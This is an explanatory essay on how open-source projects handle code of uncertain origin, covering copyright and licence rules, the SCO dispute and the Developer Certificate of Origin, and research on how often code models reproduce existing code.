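# How open-source projects handle code of uncertain licence origin, and how that practice applies to AI-assisted code

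## What a project needs to know about the origin of code

Open-source software is software whose authors publish the source code, the text that programmers write and edit, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Much of it is built from contributions by people who have never met. A contributor prepares a patch, a set of proposed changes to the project's files. A maintainer, one of the people with authority over the code, reads the patch and either merges it or rejects it. A maintainer can learn a lot about whether a patch works by reading and testing it, but very little about where its text came from.

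The provenance of a piece of code is who wrote it, from what sources, and under what terms it was passed on. It matters because code is copyrighted as soon as somebody writes it down, and a project that distributes code without the owner's permission generally infringes, even if nobody in the project knew. Open-source projects had practices for managing this risk long before language models could program. It is still unclear how well those practices work for AI-assisted code, which is code that a language model wrote or substantially shaped and a person then submitted.

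### Licences in and out

Open-source licences are broadly either permissive or copyleft. A permissive licence, such as MIT or BSD, allows almost any reuse, including in a closed product, if the copyright notice stays in place. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms and make the source available. A company that ships a product built on a GPL parser, for example, would have to offer its customers the source code of the combined program.

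An open-source licence is permission from the copyright holder. If a contributor had no rights in a function, the project and anyone who downloaded the code received none either, even though the repository's licence file appears to cover it.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts the Linux kernel and many other projects, distinguishes between outbound and inbound licenses in *Contributions to Projects*. A project distributes its code under the outbound license and receives contributions under the inbound license. By custom, the two are the same. The foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* says that under this "inbound == outbound" model, the project gets the same rights from a contributor that it gives to everybody else.

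Some projects back the custom up with a written statement such as the DCO, in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. According to *The Licensing Corner*, the vast majority of open-source projects have used no contributor agreement or certificate, which leaves them at best with an implied licence. Lawyers disagree about how reliable an implied licence is. In December 2025, subscribers to an Open Source Initiative mailing list were still debating this in the thread *Contributor Clauses in Licenses*. One had written that no wording inside a licence could bind his own contribution. Another replied that the first could hardly have modified the project without accepting its licence. The dispute has limited bearing on provenance, because even a perfectly drafted inbound licence covers only the rights the contributor had.

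### The copyright rules that matter

The rules described here are mainly American. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection. *17.1 Preliminary Instruction—Copyright*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, describes the expression as the "how" and the idea as the "what". Anyone may write a program that sorts appointments by date, because that is a "what", but the particular lines one programmer wrote to do it are a "how".

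This line is hard to draw for code, because all code serves a function. The best-known dispute over it was Oracle's suit against Google. Google had written its own code for 37 packages of the Java API, the library of ready-made functions that Java programs call, but had kept Java's names and organisation so that programmers would find them familiar. *Order re Copyrightability of Certain Replicated Elements* (2012), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cleared Google on the names and organisation, and held that anyone may write their own code to carry out the same function. In *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2014), the appeals court reversed the ruling on names and organisation, holding that a work that serves a function still gets protection if its author had several ways to write it. The Supreme Court ended the dispute in 2021, ruling that Google's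 copying was fair use, an American doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying. Neither side ever disputed that Google's own implementations were lawful.

In the same trial, the jury found that Google had infringed copyright by copying a nine-line function, rangeCheck, into an operating system of more than 15 million lines. The verdict shows that copying even a very short passage can infringe, but the damages phase never took place, so the jury did not decide how much Google should pay.

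To win an infringement case, an owner must prove a valid copyright and the copying of protected elements. Few people admit to copying, so owners usually prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are substantially similar. If the similarity is striking enough, they need not prove access. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*, either kind of proof creates a presumption of copying, which the defendant may rebut with evidence of independent creation. If two programmers independently write nearly identical functions, neither has infringed the other's copyright. Copying is also not infringement when so little is taken that the average audience would not recognise it.

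The Ninth Circuit's *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined* lets the jury find access if "whoever created the work owned by the defendant" had a reasonable opportunity to see or copy the original, even if the defendant did not. So it may not help a project that its maintainers had never heard of the older program, if the contributor had.

Good faith is generally no defence either. Goold (2021) explains in *Moral Reflections on Strict Liability in Copyright* that users are liable however carefully they tried to avoid infringing. His example is *De Acosta v. Brown* (1944). Beth Brown copied parts of another writer's screenplay into a biography, and Hearst Magazines contracted with her to publish extracts. Hearst neither knew of the copying nor had reason to know, but the court held it just as liable as Brown. Goold thinks the rule is unfair and prefers one based on negligence.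 American law was once closer to that. According to the legal historian Reese, until 1909 it barred the sale of infringing copies only if the seller knew they were infringing.

*Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (Walker, 1992) is a similar case involving software. Claude Arney left Computer Associates for a rival, Altai, and took source code with him in breach of his employment agreements. He then wrote a component called OSCAR, copying about 30% of its code from his old employer's program. Nobody else at Altai knew. Altai sold products containing OSCAR for more than three years and seems to have learned of the copying only when it was sued, but it still had to pay $364,444.

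Damages can be lower when the infringement was innocent. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024) lets a copyright owner claim statutory damages, which the court sets between $750 and $30,000 per work instead of measuring the owner's loss. The maximum rises to $150,000 for wilful infringement, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect infringement. The court can decline to make that reduction, as the Ninth Circuit's *17.38 Copyright—Damages—Innocent Infringement* (2023) notes. An owner can generally claim statutory damages only for a work registered before the infringement began, or soon after publication. Other owners must prove their losses or the infringer's profits.

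The core rules are similar elsewhere. The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009) protects the expression of a computer program but not the ideas and principles underlying the program or its interfaces. In Britain too, reaching a similar result by independent work does not infringe, according to the law firm Hall Ellis' *Where do you start with copyright law*. Countries differ more in their defences and remedies. European countries mostly rely on lists of specific exceptions and have no general fair use doctrine. In Australia, an infringer who proves that the infringement was innocent owes no damages but must still hand over profits, according to Dundas Lawyers' *Quick summary of innocent infringement of copyright*.

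### How human contributions go wrong

Arney knew he was breaking his agreements. Most bad contributions are duller than that, and the people who make them often mean well.

Sometimes a contributor's employer owns the code. If a developer at a bank fixes a bug in a logging library as part of her job, the bank normally holds the rights in the fix, and she can't license it to the project without the bank's consent.

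A student might paste a function from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, into an MIT-licensed project without crediting its author. The site publishes answers under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and requires adaptations to be shared under the same terms, but the project now offers the function under the MIT licence.

Licences can also be incompatible even when the copying itself was allowed. For example, someone might copy a compression routine from a GPL program into a permissively licensed library. The routine's author allowed reuse only if the combined work is released under the GPL, but the library's licence allows users to put it in closed products.

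Copyright and licence notices can also get lost. A contributor might take a BSD-licensed file, delete the names and licence text at the top because they look like clutter, and submit the rest. The reuse would have been lawful if the notice had stayed, since keeping it is nearly the only condition the author set. Removing it puts the project in breach of the licence and leaves later readers with no hint that the file had another author.

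In all of these cases, someone knew the facts. The developer knew who paid her, and the student knew which page he had open. A maintainer could have got a true answer by asking, which is mostly how the older safeguards work.

### What a code model changes

A code model is a large language model trained on source code along with other text. Its developers collect an enormous number of files, many of them from public repositories, some under permissive licences, some under copyleft licences and some with no stated licence. Software splits each file into tokens, which are short fragments such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. In training, the model receives a run of tokens and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's billions of numerical parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this across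 trillions of tokens. Later stages adjust the parameters further, for instance by rewarding code that passes its tests. The finished model is a very large set of numbers and contains no searchable archive of the files.

To generate code, a model takes the user's request and the surrounding code and computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it, and repeats the process. For an ordinary task, the likely continuation reflects patterns common to thousands of files, so the result is generic. But if a passage occurred many times in the training data, or if the prompt closely resembles the opening of one distinctive file, the most probable continuation may be the text of that passage or file. Reproduction is output that matches existing code closely enough to raise a copyright question. Researchers have measured how often it happens.

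When a model generates code, it does not record which training files shaped each line. Asking the model for its sources does not solve the problem, because it generates that answer the same way it generates code, and the answer can be wrong. An honest contributor may therefore not know where a function came from. If a coding agent copies text from a web page or another repository that it opens while working, the session log will show a trace of this, provided somebody keeps the log.

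The National Law Review's *Solving Open Source Problems with AI Code Generators* lists three legal issues: whether training on open-source code infringes, whether using the output infringes, and whether including the output puts a new program under an open-source licence. The first is mainly a problem for the company that built the model. A project deciding whether to accept a patch has to answer the other two, and it helps to keep them separate.

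One question is whether the model's output contains someone else's protected code. The ordinary test applies, but independent creation is harder to show. A contributor who wrote the code unaided can strongly support that defence by testifying, if believed, that they never saw the earlier program. A contributor who used a model may not have seen it either, even though the model was trained on it. If a court treats that training as access, the contributor's ignorance does not show that the code wasn't copied.

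A project also needs to know whether anyone owns the output of an AI tool. Copyright requires an author, and American authorities have so far required that author to be human. If no person contributed enough to count as an author, the code may have no owner. In that case the project can still use the code, but the contributor has nothing to license, and a copyleft project could not enforce its terms over those lines. This weakens the project's position against people who copy it, but does not by itself expose the project to a claim. Ownership is also a separate question from whether the output copies someone else's code, so output with no new owner may or may not infringe an existing copyright.

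### Forty lines in a library

Suppose a small library for reading calendar files carries the MIT licence. A contributor submits a 40-line function that calculates recurring dates. The maintainer reads it, runs the tests and merges it. A Linux distribution packages the next release, and a company builds it into the firmware of a meeting-room display. Two years later, the author of a GPL-licensed scheduling program finds her function in that firmware, with her variable names and a misspelt comment intact.

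She could have written those forty lines in many ways, so copyright probably protects them, and the misspelling is hard to explain as coincidence. The contributor copied her work and passed it on, and the maintainer published it. The site that hosts the repository is in the best position, because the Ninth Circuit distinguishes a service that only provides a platform from a party that selects the material or instigates the copying. A maintainer who reviews and merges a patch looks more like the second. The distribution and the display company also made and handed out copies, relying on an MIT licence that nobody in the chain had the right to grant for this function, so they are in about the same position as Hearst was.

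The display company is the most likely target because it has the most money. It will struggle to recover its loss from whoever licensed it the code, because the MIT licence disclaims all warranties, expressly including any promise that the code does not infringe. If the author registered her program in time, she can claim statutory damages from the company, but only one award for the program, not one per display. Otherwise she can claim her losses and the company's profits. Once she has written to the company, it can hardly keep claiming that it had no reason to suspect infringement, and if it keeps shipping the function it risks the higher range of statutory damages for wilful infringement. It could replace the function and update the displays, negotiate a separate licence with her, or meet the GPL's terms and release source code it had meant to keep closed.

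If the contributor had instead worked from the published calendar standard and never seen her program, the misspelt comment would be hard to explain. But if the function were plainer and he had saved some drafts, he could rebut the presumption of copying, and everyone downstream would be clear of infringement. If he had asked a code model for the function, he might be just as sincere but have no drafts to show. The maintainer would have received the same forty lines in every case.

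## The Developer Certificate of Origin

A maintainer who can't tell where code came from can still ask the contributor to vouch for it in writing. Linux kernel developers have done this since 2004 with the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). A contributor ends the description of a patch with a sign-off, a line that reads "Signed-off-by" followed by a name and an email address. By adding it, the contributor certifies a short standard statement about the right to submit the code. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and has the final say on what goes into it, proposed the system after a company had spent a year claiming that Linux contained its code.

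### SCO's list of files

The company, the SCO Group, sold versions of Unix, the older operating system whose design Linux follows. In March 2003 it sued IBM for $1 billion, alleging that IBM had misused Unix source code and put some of it into Linux. In May it began warning other companies about using Linux. It would show people the disputed code only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement, and kernel developers refused to sign.

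In December 2003, SCO (2003) sent its Unix licensees a letter listing about 65 Linux files that it claimed included code "copied verbatim" from Unix. Most were header files, which hold names and numbers that different parts of a system share.

*Linus Torvalds on SCO's latest claims* (Torvalds, 2003) discusses ctype.h, a small file of tests for whether a character is a digit, a capital letter and so on. Torvalds conceded that it looked a lot like the Unix version, but attributed this to the C language standard, which fixes the names of the tests and leaves few ways to write them. But the details differed. Unix marked digits with the flag _N, for "number", while Linux used _D.

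The 1991 Linux file also had bugs. To convert a letter to lower case, it stored the letter in a single shared variable, so two parts of a program doing this at once could overwrite each other's letter. It was also missing some necessary parentheses. Torvalds thought these were typical mistakes of a young programmer and doubted that anyone would find them in a system that was already 20 years old. He searched the web for the shared variable's odd name, _ctmp, and found only Linux code and one other project that had reused the Linux file.

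The errors here pointed to independent work, provided that Unix did not contain them too. A shared error would have suggested copying, as the misspelt comment did in the calendar example. Torvalds had no copy of the original Unix source to check, so he relied on related BSD code and an educated guess.

The origin of errno.h, a numbered list of error codes, was harder to trace. After Bubrouski (2003) posted SCO's claims to the kernel mailing list in *SCO's infringing files list*, other developers investigated. Tom Felker noticed that the first version credited its numbers to Minix, a small Unix-like system, but that a longer version with a description of each error had replaced it in mid-1992. Torvalds dated the change to about 25 July 1992 but could not remember who had made it. "It might even have been me, but I doubt it," he wrote. He suspected that a script had generated the file because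 the spacing was so regular.

Two other developers then found a July 1992 message in which H.J. Lu, who distributed the C library for Linux, mentioned additions to errno.h. Torvalds downloaded the old library and wrote a short loop to print its error messages in the right format. The output matched the kernel's list byte for byte. The search took less than a day, but it depended on strangers having kept decade-old archives. It also left open where the library's text had come from, and developers were soon asking each other for old CD-ROMs.

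### How the litigation ended

The lawsuits depended mainly on contracts and on who owned Unix, and none of this detective work decided them. SCO filed for bankruptcy in 2007. In 2010, a jury in a separate case found that Novell, another software company, owned the Unix copyrights, which left SCO with little basis for a copyright claim against Linux.

The suit against IBM continued for another 11 years. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Xinuos, Inc. v. IBM* (2026), a Utah judge ruled for IBM on the three remaining claims in 2016, and an appeals court sent one of them back for trial. In that claim, SCO alleged that IBM had filled out AIX, its own version of Unix, with code that SCO's predecessor had supplied for a joint project. The parties settled in August 2021, and the Utah court permanently dismissed the claim in November. Practical Technology reported that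 IBM paid SCO's bankruptcy trustee $14.25 million and that the trustee, in return, gave up any claim that Linux violated SCO's Unix rights.

No court held that Linux infringed SCO's copyrights, although developers found a little Unix-derived code in the kernel and removed it. Xinuos, which bought most of SCO's software business in 2011, sued IBM over the AIX code in 2021. The Second Circuit ruled in August 2026 that Xinuos had sued too late. Techzine's *A stale Unix case haunts IBM* reported that Xinuos would ask the full court to reconsider.

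### Torvalds's proposal

On 22 May 2004, Torvalds wrote to the kernel mailing list to suggest a better way to record where code came from. Torvalds (2004), in *Linus on documenting patch provenance*, complained that refuting SCO had meant searching mailing-list archives from 1992 ("Not much fun"). For ctype.h, "the horrible bugs it contained originally" had settled the matter. He joked that kernel developers no longer wrote bugs, so they would need another way to show their code's origin.

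Torvalds presented the proposal as a request for discussion, but he had already talked it over with other senior developers. On the Monday, OSDL (2004), the industry consortium that employed him, announced that he had adopted it. According to eWeek's *Torvalds Changes How Code Can Be Contributed to Linux* (2004), the change was a response partly to SCO and partly to a more general worry that code stolen from a company such as Microsoft or Cisco could end up in Linux.

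Torvalds did not think he was changing the rules. When the developer Davide Libenzi suggested that sending a patch could count as agreeing to the certificate, Torvalds disagreed. He replied on 24 May 2004 that contributors had always implied that they had the right to submit their code, and that he now wanted them to sign their names to that claim.

### What each clause certifies

The current version of the certificate, 1.1, has four clauses. A contributor who signs off certifies that (a), (b) or (c) is true of the patch, and always accepts (d). The Linux Foundation notes that contributors do not have to specify which of the first three applies. The same sign-off line can therefore mean that the signer wrote the code, adapted it or just forwarded it.

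Clause (a) covers the contributor's own work. The contributor certifies that the patch was "created in whole or in part by me" and that they have the right to submit it under the licence indicated in the file. The bank employee who fixed a logging library wrote every line of her patch, but she can't truthfully certify that right until the bank agrees. The words "or in part" allow the patch to include material from elsewhere. The contributor doesn't have to identify that material, but still certifies the right to submit the whole patch.

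Clause (b) is for patches based on earlier work. The contributor certifies that the earlier work is, "to the best of my knowledge", under a suitable open-source licence, and that this licence allows them to submit the result under the licence indicated in the file. A contributor can usually sign after adapting a BSD-licensed routine and keeping its notice, but not after moving a GPL routine into an MIT-licensed library.

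The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" appears only in clause (b). This makes some sense, since people generally know what they wrote themselves but rely on licence notices for others' work. A contributor who believed a false notice added upstream has still certified truthfully that, as far as they knew, the file had a suitable licence. Clause (a) has no such allowance, so a programmer who wrongly believes that his employer has no claim to his code has certified something false. The difference also matters for AI-assisted code, whose submitter may not know what it is based on.

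Clause (c) is for people who pass a patch along. They certify that they got it directly from someone who had certified (a), (b) or (c), and that they have not modified it. One reader of LWN, the Linux news site that republished Torvalds's message, worried that the ban on modifications would stop maintainers from making small corrections. Another pointed out that a maintainer who edits a patch can sign under (a) or (b) instead, relying on the earlier sign-off for the parts they did not write.

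Clause (d) concerns the record of a contribution rather than the code's origin. The contributor acknowledges that the project and the contribution are public, and that the project may keep and redistribute that record indefinitely, including the contributor's personal information. A record of who vouched for what would be much less useful if contributors could later have their names removed. Version 1.0 had only the first three clauses. *Update DCO ("signoff") rules to 1.1* (Torvalds, 2005) added the fourth in June 2005 and left the others unchanged. *Evolving the Signed-off-by tag* (Rodriguez, 2013) linked the clause to Britain's Data Protection Act, and the Linux Foundation now mentions the European Union's privacy rules as well.

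### One patch on its way to Torvalds

Suppose Mira Holm, a hobbyist, fixes a bug in the driver for her wireless card. She emails the patch to Tomas Reyes, who maintains the kernel's wireless code. He adds a missing error check and sends the patch on to Torvalds, who applies it as it is. Leaving out the email addresses, the description now ends like this:

```
Signed-off-by: Mira Holm
Signed-off-by: Tomas Reyes
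Signed-off-by: Linus Torvalds
```

Holm certifies under clause (a) that she wrote the fix and may submit it under the kernel's licence. Reyes changed the patch, so he cannot use clause (c). He certifies under clause (b) that he built on work which, as far as he knows, carries a suitable licence, and that he may submit the modified version. He believes the licence is suitable mainly because Holm signed off on the patch. Torvalds changed nothing, so he can use clause (c), which requires only that Reyes had certified the patch and gave it to him.

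Torvalds now usually pulls batches of commits from his maintainers with Git, the version-control program he wrote in 2005. Pulling leaves the commits unchanged, so most sign-off chains end with the maintainer, and Torvalds's name appears on the merge.

If Holm had written the fix for her employer, the first public sign-off might have been someone else's. Andi Kleen, another kernel developer, pointed out in 2004 that managers often send in patches in place of the authors, and that some companies go to great lengths to keep their developers' names secret. Torvalds replied on 24 May 2004 that he had designed the procedure to allow for this. He said that if a company has a "release person" who approves outgoing code, that person should sign. The author may also have signed internally, but an outside maintainer would not know or care.

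The certificate of origin need not name the originator. Torvalds said that, at least for him, the chain of people who passed a patch along was mostly more important. By 2004 most patches reached him through subsystem maintainers, and he often lacked the expertise to judge them himself. When something broke, he wanted the name of the responsible maintainer rather than that of a stranger who might have moved on. He also trusted patches because of who had sent them to him, even when he did not know the author. Everyone in the chain tends to know the "next hop", as he put it, but often nobody knows the whole chain. Writing down each hop also kept a record of the people who edited a patch on the way.

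Only part of this reasoning is about copyright, and LWN readers disagreed about which part mattered. One thought the purpose was to know whom to ask when a change caused technical problems. Another asked why Torvalds had brought up SCO if that was the purpose.

Torvalds expected people to suggest digital signatures, and said in advance that the proposal was "not about proving authorship". He wanted to document how kernel developers already worked, so that they could show it to outsiders. A digital signature can show that the holder of a certain key sent a message, but the sender could have copied the code. A sign-off is even weaker proof of identity, since anyone can type any name.

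Sign-offs would have helped more with some files on SCO's list than with others. If developers had used them in 1992, Torvalds could have looked up in minutes who had sent in the new errno.h. They would have helped little with ctype.h, which Torvalds said he had written himself. SCO already disputed that claim, and a sign-off from 1991 would only have repeated it, though the earlier date would have made it somewhat more credible. The bugs in the file were better evidence that he had written it.

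### What a sign-off does not do

Nobody checks whether a sign-off is true. Many projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, use a DCO bot, which blocks a patch if the sign-off line is missing or wrongly formatted. In 2004, OSDL promised to review kernel submissions, but only to confirm that contributors had signed them. A maintainer who recognises copied code can reject it, whether or not it is signed off.

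The certificate contains no indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's losses). The Linux Foundation describes it as a one-way statement by the contributor, not a contract or a licence. Companies that wanted financial protection in 2004 had to buy it separately, and eWeek mentioned one firm, Open Source Risk Management, that sold such insurance.

Most importantly, a sign-off does not bind the real owner of the code, who has signed nothing. Even if the contributor in the calendar example had signed off on his forty lines, the author of the scheduling program could still have sued the display company.

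American copyright law is harsher than some people commenting on Torvalds's message in 2004 expected, as Hearst's case shows. One compared the maintainer to a builder who demolishes a house for a man who has falsely certified that he owns it, and argued that the builder acted in good faith and the liability falls on the liar. Another thought that Torvalds might have to remove the code but would face nothing worse. A sign-off may help a project show that it did not infringe wilfully, but it is not a defence.

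### The objections in 2004

The most serious objection was about employers. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) has contributors sign over their copyright, and it also gets a disclaimer from each contributor's employer, which stops the company from claiming later that it owned the work. Joe Buck, who defended this system, argued that the disclaimer mattered more than the copyright assignment. A sign-off does not protect a project from such a claim. Another commenter imagined a programmer who sends in one big patch and disappears. Five years later, a company says that he worked for it at the time, and the project can answer only with his statement.

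Others replied that disclaimers would involve company lawyers in every contribution, and that a contributor's current employer is only one of the people who might own the code. Jonathan Corbet, LWN's editor, added that a copyright assignment does not in itself show that the contributor had any rights to assign. These are fair points about the burden and limits of the FSF's system, but they don't show that a sign-off is as good. When the employer owns the code, its disclaimer settles the matter in a way that the employee's sign-off does not. Torvalds's "release person" removes much of this weakness, but only for companies that have one and for code that goes through that person.

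Several people worried that contributors would lie. One noted that anybody could submit a patch under a false name, and wanted digital signatures after all. Another imagined a hostile company using a mole to plant its own code in open-source projects so that it could sue them later. He thought sign-offs would help, since the same name would keep appearing on tainted patches. Someone else replied that the company's plan would backfire because the trail would lead to its own employee, though this assumes the mole used his real name.

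Kleen's complaint was more practical. He expected some companies to send the certificate to their legal departments, which would delay patches, and he feared that maintainers would have to ask every submitter who had handled the code. Torvalds, who had worked at a company like that, replied that its lawyers delayed patches regardless of the paperwork, and that copyright assignment was far worse. He also said that maintainers would not need to question anyone, because the sign-offs would travel with the patch from the start.

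Some people were also surprised that the certificate did not mention patents. One commenter replied that a statement like "I am unaware of patent problems" would not be worth much, since it would be unclear which countries it covered and how hard the contributor had looked.

### Spread and results

The DCO has spread well beyond the kernel. The Linux Foundation says that virtually all the projects it hosts use it. The Eclipse Foundation, which also hosts many projects, publishes a copy of the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin*. Small projects have adopted it too, including the mail program OfflineIMAP (*Developer's Certificate of Origin*). Signing off takes contributors very little effort, since Git adds the line if they type "-s" when they commit.

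For years the certificate was just a passage in the kernel's instructions for submitting patches, which made it awkward for other projects to borrow. Rodriguez's 2013 talk describes an attempt to turn it into a standalone document, which was complicated because nobody was sure who had written the text or under what licence. The lawyer Richard Fontana thought that Diane Peters might be the author and that the text was probably not copyrightable. The current version carries a Linux Foundation copyright notice and allows anyone to copy it but not to change it.

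There is very little evidence on whether the DCO prevents disputes or helps to resolve them. Nobody seems to have compared projects that use it with projects that don't, and no well-known court decision has depended on a sign-off. The DCO could not have helped against SCO's list, because the disputed files that Torvalds traced dated from more than a decade before it existed. No company has since attacked Linux on the same scale, but this may have more to do with how badly SCO fared than with the DCO.

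How the DCO could help is clearer in ordinary cases. A student about to paste a Stack Overflow answer into an MIT-licensed project might read clause (b) and realise that he can't sign, though after a few dozen patches, adding the sign-off with "-s" is mostly a habit. If a maintainer discovers that a patch was copied, the sign-offs show who handled it and what else came in under the same name.

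## How often AI models reproduce existing code

Anyone who signs off on AI-assisted code takes some risk that the model copied it from somebody else. Researchers have tried to measure that risk since 2021. Their results range from about one suggestion in 11,000 to nearly one task in six for one 2026 model. The results differ mainly because the researchers gave the models very different work and counted different things as copying.

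### What counts as reproduction

A verbatim reproduction has the same text as existing code, usually ignoring spaces and line breaks. A near-verbatim reproduction has small changes, such as a different variable name or comment. Researchers detect near-verbatim reproductions by setting a cut-off on a similarity score, so the rate they report depends on the cut-off. A functional reproduction behaves like the original but has different text.

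In the calendar example, a model that outputs the 40 lines, including the misspelt comment, has reproduced them verbatim. If it corrects the spelling and renames two variables, the reproduction is near-verbatim. If it writes a differently organised function that handles an unusual date exactly as the author did, it may have reproduced her logic, or it may have produced the same behaviour independently, since two programs that follow the same standard should return the same dates.

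Verbatim and near-verbatim copies matter most for copyright, because copyright does not protect what a function does. But even identical text can be a coincidence, because short functions for common tasks look much alike whoever writes them. A good measurement has to rule out such coincidences.

### Copilot in daily use

Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, suggests code while a programmer types. GitHub (2021) examined 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to employees during an internal trial. It then selected those that shared at least 60 consecutive "words", or roughly six lines of code, with the training data. Each bracket and punctuation mark counted as a word.

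Only 473 suggestions passed the filter, and a GitHub engineer sorted them by hand. He removed near-repeats, which left 185, and then another 144 that were repetitive filler, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or the usual way of doing a common task. The remaining 41 looked like real quotation. That is one for every ten weeks that an employee used Copilot with Python.

GitHub was studying its own product. The filter would have missed shorter passages and many near-verbatim ones, since a renamed variable can break up a long match. Sorting the matches also involved judgement, though GitHub published them so that others could check its decisions. Still, the study is a rare measurement of how often the model copies code during people's normal work, when nobody is trying to make it do so.

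In 2023, GitHub introduced a check that compares suggestions with the public code on its site (GitHub, 2023). According to GitHub's current documentation, matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. The check compares about 150 characters, including the code around the suggestion. These may be only a few routine lines, so many matches are weak evidence of copying. However, the check does not cover private repositories or code hosted elsewhere. In 2021, about 0.1% of suggestions passed GitHub's stricter filter, and fewer than a tenth of those were quotation.

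The closest thing to a current figure for everyday coding is "less than one percent". No 2026 study seems to have measured how often patches submitted to open-source projects contain reproduced code.

### Tests on widely copied functions

Other researchers have tested whether models continue existing code when given its beginning. In *CodeIPPrompt*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2023) built prompts from licensed code, and every model they tested produced output they considered infringing. But output that resembles open-source code does not infringe if the user meets the licence's conditions for reuse.

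Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, tried to separate copying from coincidence. They first asked an open model, WizardCoder, to complete 10,000 Python functions from its training data and 10,000 that it had not seen. Some of its completions of unseen functions were identical to the originals, so similar text alone could not prove copying. The researchers settled on a stricter standard, modelled on the legal idea of striking similarity:

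- The original function has more than ten lines.
- It has a cyclomatic complexity above three, which means at least three points where the program chooses between paths.
- The two texts score above 0.6 on at least one of three similarity measures.
- They share at least one identical comment.

WizardCoder produced 24 completions that met this standard, all for functions in its training data. In a second round, two models produced 33 such completions, again all for functions in the training data. Five developers and three lawyers compared each of the 33 with the function it matched, without knowing where the code came from. On average, each reviewer ruled out independent creation in 32 of the 33 pairs.

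Xu and colleagues then tested 14 models on 4,187 functions from widely copied files. Depending on the model, between 0% and 2.17% of completions met the standard. The rate was 1.12% for GPT-4o and 2.01% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both among the best models of 2024 but now far out of date. These figures probably overstate the rate in ordinary work, because half of the functions came from files found in at least 54 projects, and the prompt included the function's name, its documentation and the top of its file. But the standard also misses a lot of copying, because a model could reproduce a function's code word for word and still not meet it if it left out the comments.

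Functions under copyleft licences made up 27% of the benchmark but only 25 of the 435 matches, or about 6%. One likely reason is that some developers remove copyleft code from their training data. StarCoder2's developers checked licences file by file, and that model had no copyleft matches. Checking only the repository's licence works less well, because a copied GPL file may be in a repository whose stated licence is permissive.

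When a completion met the standard, the researchers asked the model for the licence. GPT-4o named the correct licence for 85% of its matches with permissively licensed code, but always answering "Apache 2.0" might have done about as well, because 84% of the permissive functions in the benchmark were under that licence. The models named the correct licence for only 2 of 25 copyleft matches, both from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

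Asking a model to link to the source of its code is not much more reliable. Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, found that 66% of the links from Bing CoPilot and 28% of those from Gemini were relevant. When they asked Gemini directly for its sources, it often replied that it had written the code itself.

### What makes reproduction more likely

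Each additional copy of a passage in the training data makes a model more likely to predict it, and so to reproduce it. All 41 quotations in GitHub's study came from passages found in at least ten files, and 35 came from passages found in more than a hundred. In one case, Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the text of the GPL, which appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data.

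In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) tested this with six older models. They trained the models further on 25 Python repositories that were newer than the models, so they knew exactly when the models had first seen the code. They took 3,000 passages of 100 tokens, gave each model the first half of each passage and allowed it five attempts to produce the second. An attempt counted as a reproduction if it matched exactly or scored above 0.85 on a similarity measure designed for code.

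The models reproduced licence texts far more often than documentation, data or code, but only about 21 of the 3,000 passages were licences, so the exact rate for them is uncertain. The odds of reproduction were higher for passages that occurred more often (odds ratios of 3.17 across the broad types and 8.91 within code) and lower for more complex passages (0.60 and 0.38 respectively). The models were trained on the same files six times, so the rates may not apply to other models.

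Models mostly repeat licence texts and simple, common code, which rarely get a project into trouble. But popular code can still have an owner. If hundreds of projects have copied a GPL function and removed its notice, the training data will contain hundreds of copies, often from repositories with a permissive licence. Filtering by repository licence would then leave many of them in, and the repetition would make a model more likely to reproduce the function.

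More context can make a model either more or less likely to reproduce existing code. A longer extract from a distinctive file leaves fewer plausible continuations besides the original. But if the context comes from the user's own project, more of it should make the output more specific to that project. GitHub found that Copilot reproduced existing code mostly near the start of files, when it had little context. A fix deep inside an existing driver is therefore probably less likely to copy existing code than a whole new file.

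Specific requests have a similar effect to a long extract. A request for a date parser has many reasonable answers, but one that lists a particular library's classes, functions and error messages may match only one piece of existing code.

### Functional memorization

Tests that compare text cannot detect when a model reproduces a function's logic in different words. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues tested four open models for this in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (June 2026). For each model, they compared a version trained on certain code with an earlier or less specialised version that had not been trained on it. If only the first version reproduced a function, it had probably learned the function from the extra training.

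The researchers selected up to 5,000 functions from each dataset, each 10 to 50 lines long and containing some logic an owner might want to protect. They gave both versions the function's signature and up to 250 tokens of the preceding code, but no description of what the function did. A coding agent then ran the original and the two completions on about ten inputs and compared everything they did, including the values they returned and the files they wrote. A completion counted as functionally equivalent if it behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.

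In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version of the model wrote a function with the same logic but a different structure, and its output matched the original's on 80% of the inputs. The earlier version's function matched on none. The later version's function scored only 0.26 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, and would have passed an ordinary check for copied text.

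For between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions, depending on the model and language, only the later version produced code that behaved like the original, and the text of that code was different. For another 0.3% to 1.0%, only the later version reproduced the original nearly verbatim. The study's 32-billion-parameter model reproduced the behaviour of functions more often than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The functions that the larger model reproduced in different text had on average 83 close matches in its training data that were similar in meaning but different in text, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce.

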